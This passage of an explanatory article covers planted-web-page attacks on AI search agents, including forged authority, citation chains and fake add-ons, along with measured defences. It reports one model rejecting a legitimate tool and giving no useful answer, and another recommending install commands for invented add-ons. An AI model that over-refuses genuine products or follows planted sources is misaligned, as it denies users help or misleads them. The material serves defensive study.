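The prompt reduced the attacker's success by 6.8, 7.1 and 11.4 percentage points. On average, OpenClaw made DeepSeek and MiniMax harder to manipulate and Gemini slightly easier, but the success rates of some attacks changed much more. A single forged authority succeeded against Gemini in 59.1 per cent of cases inside OpenClaw, up from 27.3 per cent, but became less successful against the other two models. The researchers did not find out which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

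The prompt's effect also depended on the kind of evidence. For Gemini, it cut the success rate of hidden false facts from 18.2 per cent to zero and that of false consensus from 72.7 to 54.5 per cent. But the citation chain succeeded in 68.2 per cent of cases with the prompt and 65.9 per cent without it, a difference of one question. This is probably because the chain supplies what the model is instructed to look for, an apparently authoritative source and two others that agree with it. The instruction to find independent sources helps only if the model can identify which sources are independent. DeepSeek and MiniMax did better, but the chain still worked on them in 45.5 and 25.0 per cent of cases respectively.

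Developers can also treat an agent's research plan as suspect. In FORGE, showing an agent the user's original question at each planning step roughly halved the influence of the planted documents.

#### What too much suspicion costs

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented product in the main SearchGEO test. Chen and colleagues then asked the same model and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations, such as running a payroll.

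| Search results | What the model did | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was legitimate | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three planted pages | Recommended the invented add-on | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Claude rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate tool, in eight of ten clean cases. GPT-5.4-mini was helpful in every clean case, but in every attacked case it gave the exact command for installing the invented add-on. In a related test, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 invented add-ons.

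Claude was more likely to deny that the tool existed when the stakes were higher. When four tasks were changed so that the add-on would only read information, such as a summary of flight prices, Claude no longer denied this, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It also made no false rejections in three clean questions about another assistant, Hermes, or in eight about ordinary developer tools. The problem may therefore be specific to OpenClaw, but these samples are too small to estimate how often Claude rejects other new products.

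Both errors occur because a model cannot easily distinguish a genuine product released last month from an invented one when it has learned nothing about either. A model that rejects both protects users from the fake but also rejects every genuine new product. It will still score well if the success rate is measured only on attacks.

### Checking the answer and showing the sources

The last chance to catch a planted claim is after the model has written the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether software could spot a manipulated report by comparing it with a clean report on the same question. The average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical in meaning. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80, so the manipulated reports did not stand out. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline, but the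 check would probably still have failed, because a single false recommendation changes very little of a long report.

A better check is to have software list the most important claims in an answer, such as a recommendation or a dose, and count the independent sources behind each. It can then attach a warning to any claim with only one source. In the data-void experiment, nearly three-quarters of the affected answers had no warning. The warning has to be specific, such as "the only source is a forum comment posted last week". A general notice like "AI can make mistakes" appears under true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help readers judge a particular answer.

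Operators could show the same information next to each link: who published the page, when, and whether strangers can edit it. This takes little work and removes no honest pages, so it avoids the worst effects of over-suspicion. But it only helps people who read it, and few people click on the links even now. Operators can also pass the information to the model, as long as the search software, not the page's author, writes the label.

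### Deciding whether a defence is worth using

A defence that blocks many attacks can still make a system worse if attacks are rare and it spoils many honest answers. It is worth using when

q × b × H > (1 − q) × c

Here q is the share of questions for which the system fetches a planted page, b is how much the defence lowers the attacker's success rate, c is the share of clean answers it spoils, and H is the number of spoiled answers that would do as much harm as one manipulated answer.

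If the defence prompt on Gemini (b = 6.8 per cent) spoils 1 per cent of clean answers, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the prompt does more good than harm only when the system fetches planted pages for more than about 13 per cent of questions. If a manipulated answer is ten times as harmful as a spoiled one, the threshold falls to about 1.4 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is made up, because the SearchGEO comparison counted recommendations of the invented product and not the loss of useful answers, so an operator has to measure that loss separately.

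Measuring a defence requires four sets of runs on the same questions: clean and attacked, each with and without the defence. The attacked runs should include cases where planted pages outnumber genuine ones, because a vote or a grouping filter can appear to work very well until they do. The clean runs should include real but little-known products, to catch the kind of error that Claude made with OpenClaw. Results should be kept separate for each kind of evidence, because combined results could obscure the fact that a defence stops hidden text but fails on citation chains.

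Detecting a small improvement takes a large sample. An assessor who used different questions for the two conditions would need about 680 independent answers for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent. Using the same questions for both usually reduces that number. The operator should also test defences together. A filter that stops 80 per cent of attacks and a prompt that stops half of the rest would let through 10 per cent if their failures were unrelated, but a well-written false article may well get past both.

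### Matching the defence to the subject

The threshold differs so much between questions that one setting for the whole system is a poor choice. The pairings below are inferences from the experiments, because no study has compared these defences across subjects.

| Kind of question | Defence that fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Well-documented fact | Separate answers from each page, then a vote | False claims too recent for genuine pages to correct |
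| Common health, finance or legal question | Preference for official and professional sources | Invented services that contradict no official page |
| New product, company or term | A minimum of two independent sources, or a statement that little is known | Honest newcomers with only one source |
| Breaking news | Waiting for several newsrooms, and treating their silence on a major event as evidence | True reports in the first minutes |
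| "Best" product or service | Grouping pages by origin, and showing who wrote or paid for them | Coordinated pages with no visible connection |
| Practical advice from forums | Screening of recent comments, with the date and site shown | Plausible comments that nobody has challenged |

Detecting injected instructions belongs in every row, because an injected instruction can work on any subject. Blocking all forums makes sense for drug doses, but it would remove much of the best advice on cancelling a broadband contract.

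A reader has fewer tools but needs to check only one answer. The most useful step is to open the link behind the claim that matters and check whether the page supports the claim, who wrote the page and whether anyone could have posted it. If several links agree, the reader can look for signs of a common origin, such as the same unusual phrase, the same date or one study that they all cite. A search may show that the institution behind that study doesn't exist.

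Asking the question again in different words can help. Someone who has read about Ulvexa on a forum could ask which supplements doctors recommend for the same purpose, without using the product's name or the forum's vocabulary. If the product disappears from the answer, the earlier answer probably relied on pages written about it. A second AI search engine is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the systems often cite the same sites. For a medicine, an investment or a lawyer, an official register is a better check because attackers can't change it by planting web pages.
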